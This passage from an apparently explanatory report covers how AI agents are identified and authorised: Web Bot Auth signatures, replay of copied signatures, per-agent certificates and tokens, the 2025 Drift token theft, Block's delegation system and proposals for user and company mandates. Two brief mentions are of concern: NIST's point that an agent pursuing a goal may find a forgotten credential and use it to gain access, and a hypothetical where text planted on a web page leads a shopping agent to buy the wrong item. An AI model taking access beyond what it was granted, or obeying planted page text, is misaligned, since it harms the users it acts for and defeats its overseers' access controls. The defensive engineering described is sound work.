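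The Signature-Agent header has already changed in a way that affects deployed agents. In Cloudflare's 2025 proposal, the header held a single domain name. The current draft requires a labelled entry like the one in the lamp example, though some deployments still send the old form. Signers must now use the new form, while websites may accept both. An operator that added signatures in 2025 may therefore have to update them, and a website that drops the old form too early will stop recognising agents it used to admit.

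At the end of 2025, OpenAI was the only company in the AI Agent Index that signed its agents' requests. Google has since started to sign, but only some of the requests from Google-Agent, the name its software uses when it fetches pages for users. These signed requests carry the identity agent.bot.goog. Google is still testing the protocol with some of the agents on its own servers.

Google advises websites to keep checking internet addresses, User-Agent names and *reverse DNS*, a lookup of the domain name that belongs to an address. Its reasons for moving slowly are that the draft may change and that websites have built their systems around the older checks for decades. A site that blocked every unsigned Google-Agent request would turn away real ones. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google Testing Web Bot Auth To Verify AI Agent Requests*, sites whose network does not already check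 signatures have no urgent need to act during the experiment.

Amazon, like Browserbase and Anchor Browser, supplies cloud browsers to other developers' agents, and it signs the traffic of its AgentCore Browser. Cloudflare publishes signing keys for its own browser service. Payment companies have adopted the protocol too. Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce* describes how Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay use it to recognise shopping agents registered with a payment network. A shop can learn somewhat more from these agents' signatures, because it can rely on the network's registration as well as the agent's domain.

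Cloudflare, Akamai and the security company DataDome check signatures, and DataDome accepts AgentCore's among others. Rijo also lists Vercel, the online shop platform Shopify and the login company Stytch as supporting the protocol. Cloudflare's *Verified bots* also admits bots that identify themselves by published addresses or reverse DNS, so its "verified" label doesn't prove that a bot signs its requests. The draft requires no earlier contact between operator and website, but an operator has to register its key directory with Cloudflare before Cloudflare counts its traffic as verified.

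This list of companies makes adoption look wider than it is. In Arkose's data, almost all legitimate agent sessions still lacked a verified identity. A website that wants to admit large operators can still use their signatures, but as Meunier and Major put it, a missing signature does not show that the sender is automated, human or hiding something.

### Stolen keys and copied signatures

Anyone who steals the operator's private key can sign anything as the operator. The protocol has no way to revoke a key, so the operator can only delete it from the directory and wait for each website's stored copy of the directory to expire. In Meunier and Major's example, copies last one day, so some websites could accept the thief's signatures for up to a day after the deletion.

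Meunier and Major describe short signature lifetimes as the only faster remedy. Short lifetimes help against the reuse of copied signatures but do little against someone who has stolen the key and can sign new requests. Separate keys for separate agents would limit the damage better, and the draft recommends them.

The draft also tells websites to keep their stored keys when a directory is unreachable. Otherwise a fault at the operator would disable all its agents at once. But an attacker who stole a key and knocked the directory offline might be able to use the key for longer.

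Copying a signed request is easier than stealing a key. Encryption hides the request from outsiders in transit, but the content delivery network and the website's servers decrypt it, and a carelessly configured log may record its headers. The copy passes the signature check only at the same website, because the signature covers the domain, and only until the signature expires.

How much an attacker can do with a copied request depends on which parts of it the operator signed. The draft accepts a signature that covers only the domain and the Signature-Agent entry.

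| Signed parts, besides the Signature-Agent entry | What someone with a copied signature can send to the same website before it expires |
|---|---|
| Domain | Any type of request, to any page, with any content |
| Domain, type of request and path | The same type of request to the same page, with different search terms or form contents |
| Full address and type of request | The same request with different form contents |
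| Full address, type of request and a hash of the contents | An exact repeat of the request |

The lamp request and the ChatGPT request that Willison recorded in 2025 both belong in the second row. An attacker could therefore change the price limit in the lamp request ("?max=40") without invalidating the signature. That would hardly matter, but it would be more serious if the attacker could change the delivery address on an order the agent was submitting. A copied signature does not log the attacker in to the customer's account, but the copied request may also contain the login cookie.

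Signing more of the request has disadvantages. Some networks reorder the search terms in an address, which invalidates a signature over the full address. An operator can avoid this by signing individual terms. To sign a hash of the contents, the agent has to hold all of them before it sends any. Meunier and Major left this optional because most automated requests only fetch pages. Operators of agents that buy and book should probably accept the extra work.

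A signature's lifetime matters as much as its coverage. The draft recommends at most 24 hours, and ChatGPT's signature lasted one hour. Rijo reports that Cloudflare suggests about a minute, because Cloudflare does not check whether a signature has been used before. But very short lifetimes make genuine requests fail when the sender's and receiver's clocks disagree.

A website can also refuse to accept the same signature twice. The operator includes a random value in each signature, and the website records every value it has seen. This works only if all the website's servers share the record and update it at the moment of the check, which is hard for a network with servers around the world. ChatGPT's signature contains such a value, but it doesn't protect a site that relies only on Cloudflare's check.

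Operators have some reason to reuse signatures. Web connections compress repeated headers, so a reused signature takes up almost no space after its first use, while a fresh one is sent in full every time. Meunier and Major forbid using one precomputed signature as a long-lived pass, because it would then be a bearer token. A busy website can reduce its work more safely by checking one signature and then issuing a session token for later requests, as long as the token expires no later than the signature and permits no more than the signature covered.

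Leaving a test key in place is another risk. Kernel, which supplies cloud browsers, offers its customers a browser extension that signs their requests. The setup instructions start with a sample key from the published signature standard, then explain how to replace it. The sample key's private half is public, so anyone can sign with it. The draft bans such keys in real use and advises websites to reject them.

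### One signature for all of a platform's customers

A signature from a browser supplier such as Browserbase doesn't reveal which customer's agent sent the request. Browserbase presents its signature as a way to "assert the good intentions" of its customers' agents, but it can vouch for those customers only as far as it has vetted them.

Suppose one customer uses the platform to try stolen passwords at a bank. Every customer's requests carry the same signature, so the bank can either block the whole platform or tolerate the attack. Biometric Update recounts Cloudflare's comparison with Ezra, a personal assistant who runs errands for four clients. If one client has Ezra guess passwords, the bank can stop this only by banning Ezra, which also cuts off the other three clients.

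Cloudflare calls this problem *transitive trust*: a website may trust the company that runs a service without trusting everyone who uses it. Cloudflare's directory labels both ChatGPT's agent and its own browser service, Browser Run, as "intermediary". A website can see from this label that a signature covers many people, but can't use it to tell them apart.

To separate them, Cloudflare is experimenting with an existing header called Forwarded, which intermediaries use to pass on information about the original sender of a request. The platform would add information about the end user, and the website could apply its rules to that user alone. The bank could block the customer guessing passwords and keep serving the rest.

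The platform still has to be honest and careful, since the website can't independently check what the platform passes on. The platform should also sign the header, or anyone who handles the request on the way could change it. The more the header reveals, the more easily websites can track the user. A coded account number may be enough to block one customer. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports that by November sites could act on such a number, called a "Hashed User ID", though it does not tell them who the person is.

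Another approach is to give each customer a key. Kernel's customers can already sign with their own keys. Amazon wants websites to see signatures from individual agents instead of treating AgentCore "as a monolith", in Cloudflare's words, but in September 2026 it still signed with one key for the whole service. Cloudflare has proposed optional readable names in addition to keys, according to Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access*. A shop that saw research.example.cloudflare.pay, for example, would know which organisation's agent was visiting. These schemes may not identify the individual user, because an AgentCore customer may be a company with thousands of users.

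The customer and the platform can also both sign a request. In an example from Meunier and Major, Alice's agent signs a request and hands it to a remote browser, which adds a second signature over the request and the agent's signature. The website checks each signature with that signer's key. The second signature has to cover every part of the request that the first one covered, or someone could move both signatures to a different request. Two valid signatures show that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not whether Alice's agent authorised the browser to act for it, because the draft leaves delegation to other standards.

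If websites can block only the whole platform, the platform has a strong reason to expel customers who misbehave. Giving customers their own keys weakens that incentive, because websites can then judge each customer separately. A blocked customer can also set up a new domain and start again, which the protocol does not try to prevent. A website that accepts customers' keys therefore has to decide how to treat a valid signature from a domain it has never seen, and it may still want to know which platform the request came through.

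## Replacing shared keys with a credential for each agent

An organisation that runs its own agents usually also runs many of the services they call. It can issue the agents' credentials, change the services to accept them and choose when the old keys stop working. The operator of a hosted agent has no such control over other people's websites.

### How current practice hides which agent acted

In *Back to the Future*, NIST describes four common shortcuts: people share their passwords with agents, developers give them long-lived keys, organisations grant them broad access, and users run them under local accounts. All four make it harder to trace an action to a particular agent. NIST drew on public comments and talks with people in the field, so its list identifies familiar shortcuts but doesn't measure how common each one is.

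Suppose an insurer runs a claims assistant, a fraud checker and a letter writer, and all three use one API key for the claims database. One night someone downloads 40,000 claim files. The database's log shows only the key, so the download could have come from any of the three agents, a thief, or a contractor who copied the key two years ago.

When an agent logs in with a person's password, its actions are recorded as that person's. If the claims assistant logs in as Alice, a claims handler, she could later deny an approval she gave herself, and nobody could prove otherwise. NIST singles out payments and health records as areas where such proof matters. The same problem arises on the computer itself when an agent runs under a user's local account, because the operating system records the agent's commands as the user's.

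When every agent can read everything, the contents of a leak don't help identify its source. If only the letter-writing agent could read postal addresses, a leak of addresses would point to that agent. NIST adds that an agent pursuing a goal may find a forgotten credential and use it to gain more access. Its actions would then be logged under the credential's previous user.

Asking a person to approve each access doesn't solve this. NIST warns that people who receive too many requests start clicking "allow" without thinking, so their approval is poor evidence that they meant to grant access.

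### Issuing the new credentials

The replacement for a shared key combines a register entry, a short-lived certificate, a narrow access token and a key that ties the token to its holder. Standards for most of these parts predate agents. The IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026), an internet draft, describes how to combine them for agents, but the work is at an early stage. Otsuka and colleagues noted that the security section of its first version, from March, was still a placeholder.

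The organisation records each agent in a register with a name and an owner, who is responsible for what the agent does. NIST suggests SCIM, a standard for creating, updating and removing accounts across many systems, as one way to manage agents' identities.

Software can fill in part of the register. Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* (2026) describes a demonstration of Kagenti, a tool that finds each newly deployed agent and adds it to a list. Kagenti reads the agent's name, address and abilities from a description that the agent publishes, but a person still has to enter the owner. A new agent has no permissions until someone writes a rule for it, so an agent named "summarizer-everything" couldn't read anything at first.

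**The certificate.** The running program now has to prove that it is the registered agent, preferably without storing a secret that someone could copy. SPIFFE does this by having other software inspect the program. With SPIRE, the software that most directly implements the standard, the process runs as follows:

1. An administrator registers a name, such as `spiffe://insurer.example/agent/claims-assistant`, and the properties a program must have to receive it.
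2. When the claims assistant starts, it asks a SPIRE program on the same machine for a certificate.
3. The SPIRE program looks up the assistant's properties itself. These can include its system account, its exact program image and the cloud machine it runs on.
4. If the properties match the registration, SPIRE issues a certificate for the name.
5. The assistant and the database show each other their certificates, and each checks the other's before any data passes.
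6. SPIRE issues a fresh certificate before the old one expires. In Red Hat's demonstration, each lasts one hour.

Another program on the machine can't get the assistant's certificate just by asking, provided the insurer checks properties that differ between the two. If the insurer checks only the system account, and all three agents run under the same one, they all qualify for the same certificate. If it checks the exact program image, every new release must be registered before it can work, so the insurer should make registration part of its release process.

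A certificate may also identify something larger than a single agent. In Red Hat's demonstration, the certificate belongs to a service that forwards requests from several agents. The agent's name appears only in the access token sent with the request.

**The access token.** A certificate shows which program is calling but not what it may do. An access token can specify that, and OAuth has a procedure for getting one, called *token exchange*. The agent's software, or a helper program, sends a login server one token and receives another, which can be limited to a single service and a few permissions.

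In Red Hat's example, a user asks an agent to summarise a document. A helper program intercepts the request and exchanges the user's login token for one that identifies both the user and the agent. The document service checks the new token's signature and queries a policy program to decide whether to allow access. The exchange happens outside the agent service's own code, so the method suits agents that are already deployed.

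When Alice uses an agent, the policy program lets it open only the documents that both she and the agent may read. Alice may read engineering and finance documents. If she uses an agent that may read engineering and administration documents, it can open only the engineering ones for her. An agent restricted to personnel documents can open nothing for her.

The organisation should check that all its systems put the user's name and the agent's name in the same token fields. *Who's Asking?*, by Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, describes tokens with the user as the subject and the software in a separate "actor" field. This is the usual arrangement, but Red Hat's demonstration puts the agent in the subject field and Alice in the actor field. A service built for one arrangement will log Alice as the agent if it receives the other.

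A narrow token may still be a bearer token, which works for anyone who holds it. DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) ties the token to a private key. The agent's software creates a key pair, and the login server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token. With every request, the software sends a new signature covering the type of request, its address and the time.

The organisation can instead tie the token to the certificate that secures the connection. This is simpler where agents already have SPIFFE certificates, but it often fails when a gateway sits between the agent and the service, because the service then receives the gateway's certificate instead of the agent's. DPoP usually still works with a gateway in between.

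Checking a certificate and a token separately gives less protection than also having the receiving service check that they belong together. In Red Hat's demonstration, an outsider with a stolen token can't connect because they have no certificate. But a compromised service inside the network has its own certificate, so it could pass separate checks with a token it had copied.

### The Drift token theft

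The theft of Drift's OAuth tokens in 2025 showed how much damage a thief can do with bearer tokens when one supplier holds them for many customers. Companies put Drift's chat agent on their websites, and Drift's owner, Salesloft, stored the tokens that connected the agent to the companies' records in Salesforce and other systems.

According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, which summarises the investigation, the attackers had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site for storing code, from March to June 2025. They then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens. Google's advisory *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attackers exported data from customers' Salesforce systems between 8 and 18 August, then searched it for passwords and keys. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Google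 knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

Cloudflare was one of them. The attackers logged in to its Salesforce system on 12 August and explored it over several days. On 17 August they copied the text of its customer support cases in just over three minutes, as Cloudflare (2025) reconstructed from its logs. Customers had pasted credentials into some of these cases, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them all and found no sign that anyone had misused them.

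Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August, but Cloudflare first heard of the attack three days later. On 28 August, Google's investigators confirmed that the attackers had also used tokens for Drift's email connection, and Google then revoked those tokens.

The type of credential determined who could revoke it. Salesloft invalidated the affected OAuth tokens centrally by replacing its own client keys. Customers who had connected Drift with an API key had to revoke that key themselves in each third-party product.

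Shorter token lifetimes alone would probably have helped little. The attackers also had refresh tokens, which a program uses to obtain new access tokens, and their download from Cloudflare took only minutes. Tokens tied to a private key would have been useless on the attackers' own machines unless they also obtained the key. They were already inside Drift's cloud environment, so they could have taken any keys stored beside the tokens.

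Okta stopped the attackers with a much older control. It had set its Salesforce system to accept connections only from approved internet addresses, so the stolen Drift token failed, according to Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025). Many online services don't offer this control. CyberScoop reports that many companies don't use it even where they can, because someone has to set the addresses by hand with help from every supplier. It is still worth the effort for important systems. From late October 2025, attackers stole and reused tokens from another business tool, Gainsight, in the same way. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* reports that Okta again escaped.

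### Replacing the old key while agents keep working

Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September 2025 and brought it back on 16 September, with some connections to other products still missing. An organisation that isn't responding to a theft can avoid this kind of interruption by keeping the old key active until nothing depends on it.

The insurer moves the old database key into a gateway, a program between the agents and the database. Each agent identifies itself to the gateway with its new certificate, and the gateway adds the key to the agent's request, so the database needs no change. HashiCorp's Vault, a product for storing keys, has accepted SPIFFE identities directly since version 1.21, so an agent needs no extra password to reach it.

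Otsuka and colleagues describe two ways to build such a gateway. The gateway can call the database itself, which keeps every database credential away from the agents, but then an outage at the gateway stops every agent. Or it can give the agent a short-lived token for one call. This puts less traffic through the gateway, but the database has to support such tokens.

When a gateway sends every agent's requests to the database with the same old key, the database's log shows only the gateway. As Otsuka and colleagues explain, an encrypted connection identifies the caller only to the first machine that decrypts it. The gateway should therefore record which agent made each request, along with a request number that also appears in the database's log. It can do this only if each agent has its own credential for the gateway.

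The insurer then changes the database to accept the agents' own tokens as well as the old key. That lets the insurer switch one agent at a time, starting with one whose failure would do little harm, such as the letter writer. The agent's software shouldn't fall back on the old key when a token fails, because the job would still succeed, nobody would notice the fault, and the agent would keep relying on the old key.

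Running both credentials makes the change safer for the business, but it doesn't protect against theft while the old key still works.

**The insurer should log which credential each request uses**, along with the agent's name, the source address and the time. A request that uses the old key from anywhere but the gateway comes from either a program missing from the inventory or an intruder. The insurer should watch for these requests long enough to catch infrequent jobs, since two weeks of logs could miss a report that runs once a quarter.

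Before deleting the old shared key, the insurer can disable it for an hour at a quiet time, when the agents' owners are available. If a job stops, the insurer can turn the key back on, find the job's owner and issue a separate credential. After a longer trial without failures, it can delete the key.

Cloudflare worked in the opposite order after the Drift theft. It disconnected every outside product from Salesforce at once, reconnected them one by one with new secrets and stricter controls, and began replacing the secrets every week. Disconnecting everything first interrupts every integration, but it exposes hidden dependencies quickly and shuts out a thief, so it is the better choice when someone may already have stolen the keys.

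An agent that loses its access can keep producing plausible answers from increasingly old records, without any error message. As a precaution, Salesforce also disconnected Salesloft's main product, which is separate from Drift. Records stopped passing between the two systems, but Salesloft told customers that its AI agents would continue to work with the data they already had.

An agent may also ask its user for a password when its own credential stops working, which would bring back the original problem. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, includes a way to ask the user for more information during a task. NIST notes that the protocol warns against using this for sensitive information.

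| Sign of failure | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A job stops when the old key is withdrawn | The inventory missed the job | Restore the key briefly and register the job |
| An agent keeps working but its results are out of date | It is using a saved copy of the data | Check the date of the newest record it used |
| The old key remains in use after every agent has switched | An agent falls back on it, or an unknown program has a copy | Remove the key from agents' settings and trace the source address |
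| The service's log shows only the gateway | The gateway replaces the agents' credentials with its own | Pass on the agent's signed token, or match the two logs by request number |
| An agent fails about an hour after it starts | Its software loads the certificate once and misses the replacement | Make the software reload the certificate |
| All agents fail together | The gateway, SPIRE or the login server is down | Run a second copy of each |

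The insurer can't change services that other companies run. Red Hat calls this the "last mile" problem, because Amazon's file storage, GitHub and the messaging service Slack all expect different credentials. According to GitGuardian, a company that finds leaked keys, staff at Amazon's cloud business have described how an agent can exchange its SPIFFE identity for limited cloud credentials. Where a service offers nothing similar, the insurer has to keep the gateway and the old key.

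### Block's deployment

Block has described one of the few production systems that use these methods for agents. According to GitGuardian's report on a November 2025 conference, Block kept unencrypted keys in its code repositories before it moved to certificates issued through SPIRE. At the same event, an Uber engineer described a SPIRE system that can handle billions of identity checks a day. Both companies use SPIRE for their software in general, so Uber's volume is evidence of SPIRE's capacity but not about agents in particular.

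Block added a system called User Identity Delegation for agents and other software that act for employees, after considering two simpler designs. A shared agent service with only its own identity would need enough permissions to work for everyone, so an employee could use it to obtain data that they aren't allowed to see. If the service used the employee's identity instead, Block couldn't apply stricter rules to the software than to the person, such as keeping some data from an outside supplier of AI models.

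Suppose an engineer at Block asks an agent to investigate an outage. The request carries a short-lived signed token that identifies the engineer. If the work will continue after the request ends, the agent's software exchanges this token for one that names both the engineer and the software. Whenever the software presents the new token to a service, Block's system looks up what the engineer is currently allowed to do and what they have agreed to let this software do. The software receives only the permissions that appear in both. The engineer can later withdraw their consent.

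Block reports that signed user identities, tokens naming the software, consent and withdrawal are in place, and that it is extending the system to more kinds of work. For short requests, though, the token still names only the engineer. Block gives no figures for the number of agents covered, the cost, the delay added to each request or any fall in incidents. Its account is good evidence that the design works in production but doesn't show how much safer Block has become.

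Block also had a head start. According to API Evangelist's *SPIRE Case Studies*, the company, then called Square, explained in a 2020 talk how it had moved from its own identity system to SPIFFE after ten years of issuing identities to its services. An organisation with older systems and no such history should expect more work. Aembit warns that deploying SPIFFE across older and on-site systems is harder than most teams expect. Aembit gains when companies decide not to build their own system, but Block's long preparation is consistent with the warning.

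### Agents that run under a user's login

The method works best for agents on servers that the organisation controls, and poorly for agents on an employee's laptop. SPIRE has to distinguish between programs, but an agent that Alice starts runs under the same system account as her browser and her own scripts. If Alice has administrator rights, she can also alter the checking software. The agent may not even need the new credential, because it can use the logins already stored on the laptop.

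Such agents can spread quickly. MintMCP, which sells gateways for agents, reports that Block deployed its own Goose agent across a workforce of 12,000 in eight weeks by installing it automatically on company laptops.

NIST suggests running local agents in a *sandbox*, an environment that limits which files and programs they can reach. The organisation can give the sandbox its own credential and keep Alice's passwords out of it. Block's system also lets a user approve a command-line tool in a browser, after which the tool receives its own token. Services can then distinguish the tool's requests from Alice's, as long as the tool can't access her other logins.

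Moving the agent to a company server would let SPIRE cover it fully. But NIST expects local agents to persist, partly because many developers prefer to work on their own machines.

A customer also can't issue SPIRE credentials to agents that a supplier runs, such as Drift, because it can't install SPIRE on the supplier's servers. The customer can still grant the agent less access, accept its token only from the supplier's IP addresses and ask for tokens tied to a key. The first stage of NIST's project excludes agents from untrusted outside sources.

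## Tying an agent to the person or company it acts for

A shop can use a Web Bot Auth signature to identify who operates the agent that placed an order, but not which of the agent's many customers wanted it. Before agents, the shop could usually match one device, internet address and browser to one customer and build up a history, which it can't do when many customers share an agent.

A shop that deals only with an agent has little evidence of who authorised an order if a customer disputes it. Cloudflare compares this to a store that deals only with Ezra, an assistant with four clients, and can't prove which client authorised a purchase. Biometric Update reports that websites currently bear most of the cost of such failures. But in a poll of 2,026 US adults by the fraud-prevention company SEON, 65% said they would hold the company behind the agent responsible for fraud.

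Some websites avoid the problem by refusing all agents. Tiago Sada of Tools for Humanity, a company that sells proof that a user is human, names Amazon and JPMorgan Chase as examples. According to Rijo, Cloudflare argues that this is practical only while agents make up a minority of a site's visitors.

The operator usually knows which customer gave the instruction. As the identity company SpruceID points out, a provider can vouch for its users inside its own system. It is harder to give an outsider the same assurance without revealing everything about the person.

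### A permission that the user signs

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose that the user give the agent a signed permission that any service can check. Their design builds on OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth that lets one company confirm a person's login to another. The company that confirms the login is the *OpenID provider*. The procedure has four steps:

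1. The user logs in to the provider, which issues a signed *ID token* describing the user. Ordinary logins already work this way.
2. The user registers the agent with the provider. An operator could do this in the background whenever a customer creates an agent. The agent gets its own token, which may hold just an identifier or a longer description of its abilities and limits.
3. The user signs a *delegation token*, which states what the agent may do and when the permission expires. It also contains a hash of each of the other two tokens, so nobody can move it to a different user or agent.
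4. The service checks that the three tokens are genuine and belong together, and only then lets the agent act.

The service learns which agent it is dealing with, which user the agent acts for and what that user has allowed. How much it learns about the user depends on the provider. An employer knows who the user is, but an email company may know only that someone controls an address.

The hard part is writing down what the user has allowed in a form that software can check. An agent can act on "Buy me a decent lamp", but a shop's software can't check an order against it. South and colleagues recommend limiting the resources an agent can reach, such as accounts, files and websites, because ordinary software can enforce those limits even if an attacker has tricked the model. A language model can draft the rules from the user's own words. In their example, a user lets an agent work in the folders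 for "projectAlpha" but not in the financial ones. The model lists the project's folders, adds a rule that blocks "financials2023", and shows the result to the user for approval. They leave open how reliably models can translate instructions into rules.

The operator of an existing agent has to add software that registers it, stores the tokens and sends them with each request, but the model can stay as it is. Services have more to do, because the tokens are only useful if services check them.

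The user also needs a private key to sign with, and few people manage one. The operator might keep the key for the user, but could then sign permissions the user never gave. Having users sign with their own keys suits self-run agents better than most, because their users already hold the keys. A website that doesn't recognize the user's domain can rely on a provider it does recognize.

### Trusted Agent Delegation

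Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity start from a website's need to tell users apart, which doesn't always require a signed permission. They presented their framework, Trusted Agent Delegation, in November 2026 alongside Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026). The framework has four levels of identification, and a website chooses one based on how risky the agent's request is.

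| Level | What identifies the user | What the website can do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No identifier | Judge only the agent |
| Session | A code for one running instance of the agent | Stop that session without affecting other users |
| Account | A lasting code from the operator or a third party | Connect one user's visits and build up a history |
| Unique | A third party's identifier that persists everywhere, such as a government ID | Recognise a person who comes back under a new account |

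The framework also requires operators to act against abusive users whom websites report, much as email companies act on reports of spam. Cloudflare plans to ask operators for evidence of such controls before it lists them as verified.

To take part, the operator of a hosted agent would have to attach a session or account code to the agent's requests and set up a way to handle complaints. For the unique level, the user would also have to enrol with a third party. The main proposal covers only agents that don't run on the user's device, so it does little for OpenClaw or for a browser agent on a laptop. It is also far from finished. A coalition is to examine existing protocols and bring specific problems to the IETF, but Rijo notes that Cloudflare hasn't named the members, and Biometric Update found no timetable.

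Cloudflare already offers websites a related tool, a hashed user ID, that works without any change to the agent. According to Cloudflare's *Account Abuse Protection*, its software turns the details a customer enters on a site's login page into a code unique to that site. If an agent logs in to a shop with a customer's username, the shop sees that customer's code and can block that code without blocking others. The tool is in early access for large customers of Cloudflare's bot management, and each site has to switch it on.

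The code identifies a shop account, which may not belong to the person instructing the agent. A thief who gives an agent a stolen password will appear under the victim's code. An agent that buys as a guest, without logging in, has no code.

Both proposers stand to gain if websites adopt their framework. Tools for Humanity offers World ID, a credential for proving that someone is a real and unique person, and the framework gives it as an example of the unique level. Sada says World ID has more than 40 million users, nearly 20 million of whom the company has verified in person. Cloudflare sells websites tools to sort and block agents, and its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 rose 39% to $782.5 million, according to Observer's *Matthew Prince Wants Cloudflare to Gatekeep the Agentic Web* (2026). Cloudflare also decides which agents count as verified on its network. Agent Community, a site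 for people who build agents, calls this verification programme quality control for Cloudflare's paying customers and gatekeeping for the rest of the web.

### A disputed camera

Suppose Ben and Chloe use the same hosted agent. The agent buys a $480 camera with Chloe's card, and Chloe tells her bank that she never ordered it. The shop has a valid signature from the agent's operator, a card number and a delivery address. These show whose card the agent used, but not who told it to. Chloe may have changed her mind, or Ben may have stolen her card number.

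**With a delegation token**, the shop would have asked for proof of the agent's authority before accepting the order. The token names Chloe and the agent, and lets the agent spend up to $500 at this shop until Friday evening. The shop checks the signature, date and price, and keeps a copy that it can later give to the bank. The bank can verify the signature without asking the operator. If Ben had placed the order from his own account, the token would have named Ben while the card named Chloe, and the shop could have refused the sale.

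Chloe might still have a fair complaint if she asked for a tripod and text planted on a web page led the agent to buy the camera. The token would allow either purchase, so it proves that she gave the agent permission to spend but not that she wanted a camera. The token would also be misleading if someone had taken over her login and signed in her name.

With Trusted Agent Delegation, the shop might require the account level at checkout. The order then arrives with a code, say 7F3A, that the operator always uses for the same customer. The shop can look up the code's history without knowing that 7F3A is Chloe. If 7F3A has had six parcels sent to Chloe's address over two years, her denial looks weak. If the code is new, theft is more likely. The shop can refuse further orders from 7F3A while still serving Ana, Ben and Dev. It can also report the case to the operator, which can search its logs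 for the original instruction.

The evidence in this version stays with the operator, whose own agent may have made the mistake, and Chloe's bank can't check it independently. A delegation token therefore gives the shop a better chance of winning the dispute. But the account code lets the shop stop a repeat abuser without asking every customer to sign permissions, and it is easier to retrofit because the operator can add it without the customer's help. An order can carry both, so the shop could use them together.

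### Credentials for companies

When an agent acts for a business, the other party needs to know whether the business exists and whether the person who instructed the agent had the authority to do so. A *legal entity identifier* is a standard code that the other party can use to check that the business exists. Kech (2026), in *When AI agents transact, who stands behind them?*, says that more than 3.4 million entities have one. Kech is chief executive of the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), which oversees the system. He argues that a key stored in a chip can prove that an agent runs on a certain device, but not that it represents, for example, a licensed importer in Rotterdam.

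The verifiable version of the identifier is a signed credential. According to the internet draft *AGTP-LEI* (2026), GLEIF accredits the issuers that give this credential to companies. Further credentials name the people who hold particular roles in a company, such as chief financial officer.

GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026) proposes adding a credential for agents, the *Agent Mandate Credential*. In its example, a chief financial officer lets a treasury agent exchange currencies up to a fixed sum during a fixed period. When the agent finds a good time to make an exchange, it sends the payment company an instruction with the whole chain of credentials. The payment company confirms that the officer and the officer's employer are genuine, that nobody has revoked the mandate and that the payment falls within it. It then makes the payment with its own access to the banking system, so the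 agent never handles the account's passwords.

The payment company learns the name of the business, which officer gave the authority, and the limits on that authority. The agent needs a key-based identifier tied to the officer's, and its software has to present the chain and sign a record of each action. Payment companies would also need new software, which GLEIF considers the critical condition for adoption. In September 2026 the mandate still had no agreed data format, and payment companies had no standard way to receive it.

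A mandate can't contain everything that matters to a payment, because a government may put the recipient on a sanctions list an hour after the officer signs. GLEIF therefore wants the credential to hold fairly stable facts, such as who may act and up to what sum, and a separate program to apply changing rules when the payment is made. Banks, payment networks, startups, the company itself or an identity body such as GLEIF could run that program, and GLEIF admits that each has reasons to want to.

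GLEIF has a similar interest in the mandate, because the mandate would extend the use of its identifier system. The proposal still makes sense for companies that already have an identifier for dealing with banks and regulators, but it offers nothing to Chloe, a private customer.

### Credentials from payment networks

The payment networks' credentials are the furthest along. GLEIF reports that Visa and Mastercard have processed payments started by agents since December 2025. A shop can rely on the network's registration of the agent. Mastercard's system also has a component called Verifiable Intent. Operators have to join each network's scheme and build its protocol into their agents.

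Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in 2025, focuses on what the customer agreed to. The customer approves a *mandate* by confirming a particular purchase or setting rules for later ones. The shop can check the mandate, and Google intends it to leave a record, from instruction to payment, that the customer can't plausibly deny. For Chloe's camera, a mandate naming the model and price would settle more than a permission to spend $500, but one with only general rules would leave the same doubt as the delegation token. GLEIF adds that a credential can prove a customer approved purchases in advance, but courts in each country will decide whether that is enough human involvement.

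Payment networks earn money from the transactions they carry, so they have good reason to make agent purchases work. They have less reason to establish whom an agent acts for outside of payments. A card credential doesn't help when an agent files an insurance claim or logs in to read a bank statement.

### When an agent hands work to another agent

Suppose Chloe's agent asks an AI travel agent to plan a weekend away, and the travel agent passes the booking to a payment agent. The hotel deals only with the payment agent, so it needs proof of each handover to know that Chloe wants the room.

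Agents also have to verify each other's identity. South and colleagues describe a hospital's agent that sends treatment details to an insurer's agent. If the insurer's agent can't verify the sender, an impostor can submit false claims, and an insurer worried about impostors may reject genuine claims.

Permission can also leak from one agent to another. The Decentralized Identity Foundation, which develops identity standards, explains this with an old example called the *confused deputy*. Bob runs a service that turns program code into working software, and he has permission to write to a billing log. Alice may use the service but may not access the log. She asks Bob to process her code and save the result as "log.txt". Bob uses his own permission to save it and overwrites the billing records, even though each individual permission was set correctly.

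The travel agent could make the same mistake. If it can read every customer's itinerary, it might change Chloe's booking when Ben's agent asks it to change "my booking" and supplies Chloe's booking number. The travel agent should act on the permission that came with Ben's request and ignore its own wider access. It can do that only if Ben's permission is sent with the request in a form it can check.

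Proof of authority becomes harder to maintain with each extra step. The hotel has to recognise every party that issued a credential, including companies it may never have dealt with. It must also check every signature and find out whether anyone has revoked any of the permissions. GLEIF notes that checking takes more work as the chain gets longer. An alternative is to keep the details in an outside log and put only the log's hash in the credential. This makes checking quicker, but the hotel then depends on whoever runs the log.

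Saving the results of earlier checks also reduces the work of checking, but they go out of date. If Chloe withdraws her permission at noon and the hotel keeps results for an hour, the payment agent could still book at 12:45.

Spending limits cause a subtler problem. Suppose Chloe allows her agent to spend $500, and it gives one agent $300 for a hotel and a second agent $300 for trains. Each permission passes its check because it is smaller than the one it came from, but together the two agents can spend $600. Somebody has to keep a running total, which the bank that issued the card does for an ordinary card payment by checking the available funds every time. GLEIF points out that when agents pay over open networks, there may be no single company that holds the record of how much authority they have already used.

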